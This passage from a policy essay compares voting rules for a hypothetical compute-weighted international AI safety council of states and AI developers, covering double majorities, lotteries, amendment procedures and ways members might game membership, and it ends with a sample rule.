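| 20% of votes divided equally | 11 | xAI in year 5 | Two of 12.5 | 52% |
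| Square-root votes | 18 | None | Two of 12.5 | 59% |
| Three-year average | 8 | xAI in year 5 | Two of 12.5 | 52% |
| Two-point limit on yearly change | 12 | None | One of 12.5 | 54% |
| Threshold recalculated from the weights | Never | xAI in year 4 | Four of 6.25 | 26% |
| Double majority | Never | None | Three of 6.25 | Just under 50% |

The double majority does best overall. The cap looks almost as good for five years, but soon after year six any two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a majority, which leaves Meta and xAI with no power. Frozen votes avoid jumps completely but give the fastest-growing members the most reason to leave.

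The recalculated threshold protects large members best because so few proposals can pass. If developers could train any model until the council stopped them, the council would often set no limits.

### Deciding by lottery

Lotteries can make power change gradually as compute shares change. Under random dictatorship, the council draws one member to make each decision, and each member's probability of being drawn equals its share of compute. The United States would decide 75% of the time, China 15%, and the EU and the rest of the world 5% each. Each percentage point of compute a member gained would raise its chance of deciding by one percentage point.

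Random dictatorship also gives members no reason to misrepresent what they want. According to Walsh and Xia, Allan Gibbard proved that with at least three options, it is the only kind of random rule that both has this property and never picks an option when everyone prefers another.

A council could instead keep weighted votes and draw the threshold at random. *Randomized decision rules in voting games* (Berg and Holler, 1986) describes how this makes average power proportional to votes. Suppose a member has 15% of the votes and the other supporters of a proposal have 40%. The member is decisive if the threshold falls between 40% and 55%, which happens 15% of the time when the threshold is drawn evenly from 0 to 100%. The chance is still 15% if the other supporters have a different share.

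Drawing the threshold only from between 50% and 100% gives the same averages, but in the four-member council the United States would decide alone in half of the draws and the EU would be powerless in 60%. Some councils need only two thresholds. For members with 1, 2, 3 and 4 votes, Berg and Holler switch at random between thresholds of 6 and 8, which makes each member's average power match its share of the votes.

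A third method draws a committee whose members have one vote each and decide by simple majority. Di Giannatale and Passarelli always include the largest members first and set the odds by this formula:

chance that the *m* largest members form the committee = *m* × (share of member *m* − share of the next member)

The largest possible committee includes every member, so the next member's share counts as zero. In the four-member council, the United States would decide alone 60% of the time and with China 20% of the time, and all four members would vote the remaining 20% of the time. Each member's average Shapley–Shubik index would equal its compute share.

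The European Central Bank uses rotation, which is less exact. Di Giannatale and Passarelli modelled its system with 27 countries and found that Germany would have 5.3% of the national governors' power but 20.4% of the economic weight.

A safety body has good reasons to reject lotteries. Suppose xAI wants a licence for a dangerous training run and all the other developers oppose it. Under random dictatorship, xAI would have a 10% chance of approval each time it applied, and a better than even chance of at least one approval in seven applications. The treaty could limit repeat applications, but even one approved run might do irreversible harm.

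Getting influence right on average is also less useful when decisions differ so much in importance. Winning the next ten draws would not make up for losing the one that led to a catastrophe. Di Giannatale and Passarelli assume that members don't mind risk and can compensate one another with payments, but acknowledge that this may not fit political decisions. Berg and Holler add that policy is hard to keep consistent when the possible coalitions change unpredictably from vote to vote.

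Better lotteries can't remove all of these problems. Krysowski (2013), in *Strictly proportional random voting mechanisms without dummy voters*, looks for lotteries that never leave a member powerless. In the four-member council, no such lottery could match each member's chance of deciding to its compute share, because any member with at least one swing has a chance of at least 12.5% and the EU's share is only 5%. Lotteries seem better suited to small, reversible decisions, such as which data centre to inspect first.

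### A sample rule

A complete rule could combine a double majority with automatic, averaged updates:

1. **Votes.** Each member's votes equal its average share of all members' compute over the last three annual counts. Companies under common control count as one member.
2. **Decisions.** A proposal passes with more than half of the votes and more than half of the members.
3. **Updates.** Inspectors count compute once a year, on a date they do not announce in advance. The new votes take effect 30 days later without a vote.
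4. **Membership.** Anyone with at least 3% of the members' compute may join.
5. **Amendments.** Changing any of these rules, including the unit of compute, takes more than half of the votes and three-quarters of the members, in two votes three years apart. The existing rules apply in the meantime.

Among the four states, the United States would have a veto but could not decide alone. Over the five years of growth, OpenAI's share of power among the developers would rise from 24.1% to 33.3%. There would be two jumps of 6.25 points, and nobody would be powerless. Because averaged votes lag behind compute, developers with 48% of the compute could sometimes outvote those with 52%. This is a small drawback compared with the benefit of making short leases less worthwhile.

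A member could still exploit the count of members by helping allies join. In year five OpenAI would have 43.6% of the averaged votes and would need two partners to pass a proposal. Suppose it had let two start-ups use enough of its chips for each to join with 3% of the votes, leaving OpenAI with 37.6%. The council would have seven members, so a proposal would need four. If the start-ups always voted with OpenAI, it would need only one other partner, which could be Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. With Meta, the four would have 51.9% of the votes, enough to pass any proposal.

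The rule on common control would not prevent this if the start-ups had their own shareholders. The treaty could also treat a company as a member's affiliate if it got most of its compute from that member, but that might exclude an established developer with one main supplier. Letting members vote on each application would keep out dependent start-ups, but also real competitors.

States could use the same trick if countries with little compute could join. In a council of nine, the United States could pass anything with only four dependable allies, as long as it kept more than half of the votes.

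### Who should control the weights?

If weighted votes alone decide amendments, the largest members can protect their position. At the start, four of the five developers could each block a change under the IMF's 85% threshold, since only xAI has less than 15%. If each member has one vote and a simple majority is enough, the three smallest developers could give everyone equal votes despite having only 43% of the compute, and the two largest might then leave.

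Parts of the World Bank require support from set shares of both members and votes. Forethought reports that amendments at the International Finance Corporation, which invests in private companies, need three-fifths of the members and 85% of the votes. The International Development Association, which lends to the poorest countries, requires the same share of members and 80% of the votes. The sample rule lowers the vote requirement to half, so that a developer with 16% of the compute can't block a change by itself.

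The delay between the two votes makes it harder to design an amendment for immediate advantage, because all three counts in the average would be new by the second vote and members could not be sure three years ahead who would gain. Berg and Holler describe a similar procedure in Finland, where parliament could approve a constitutional change by simple majority but had to pass it again by two-thirds after the next election.

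The United States would still have a veto over amendments in the four-member council, so it could block changes to the formula. Under the sample rule, though, votes would still follow the formula as compute shares changed. The veto would therefore do less damage than the one the United States has in the IMF, where it can block changes to the shares themselves.

Members should therefore not control the annual calculation. Inspectors could publish each member's total and the arithmetic behind it, and an independent panel could hear appeals. The new votes should apply during an appeal, because otherwise a member about to lose votes could keep them by disputing the count.
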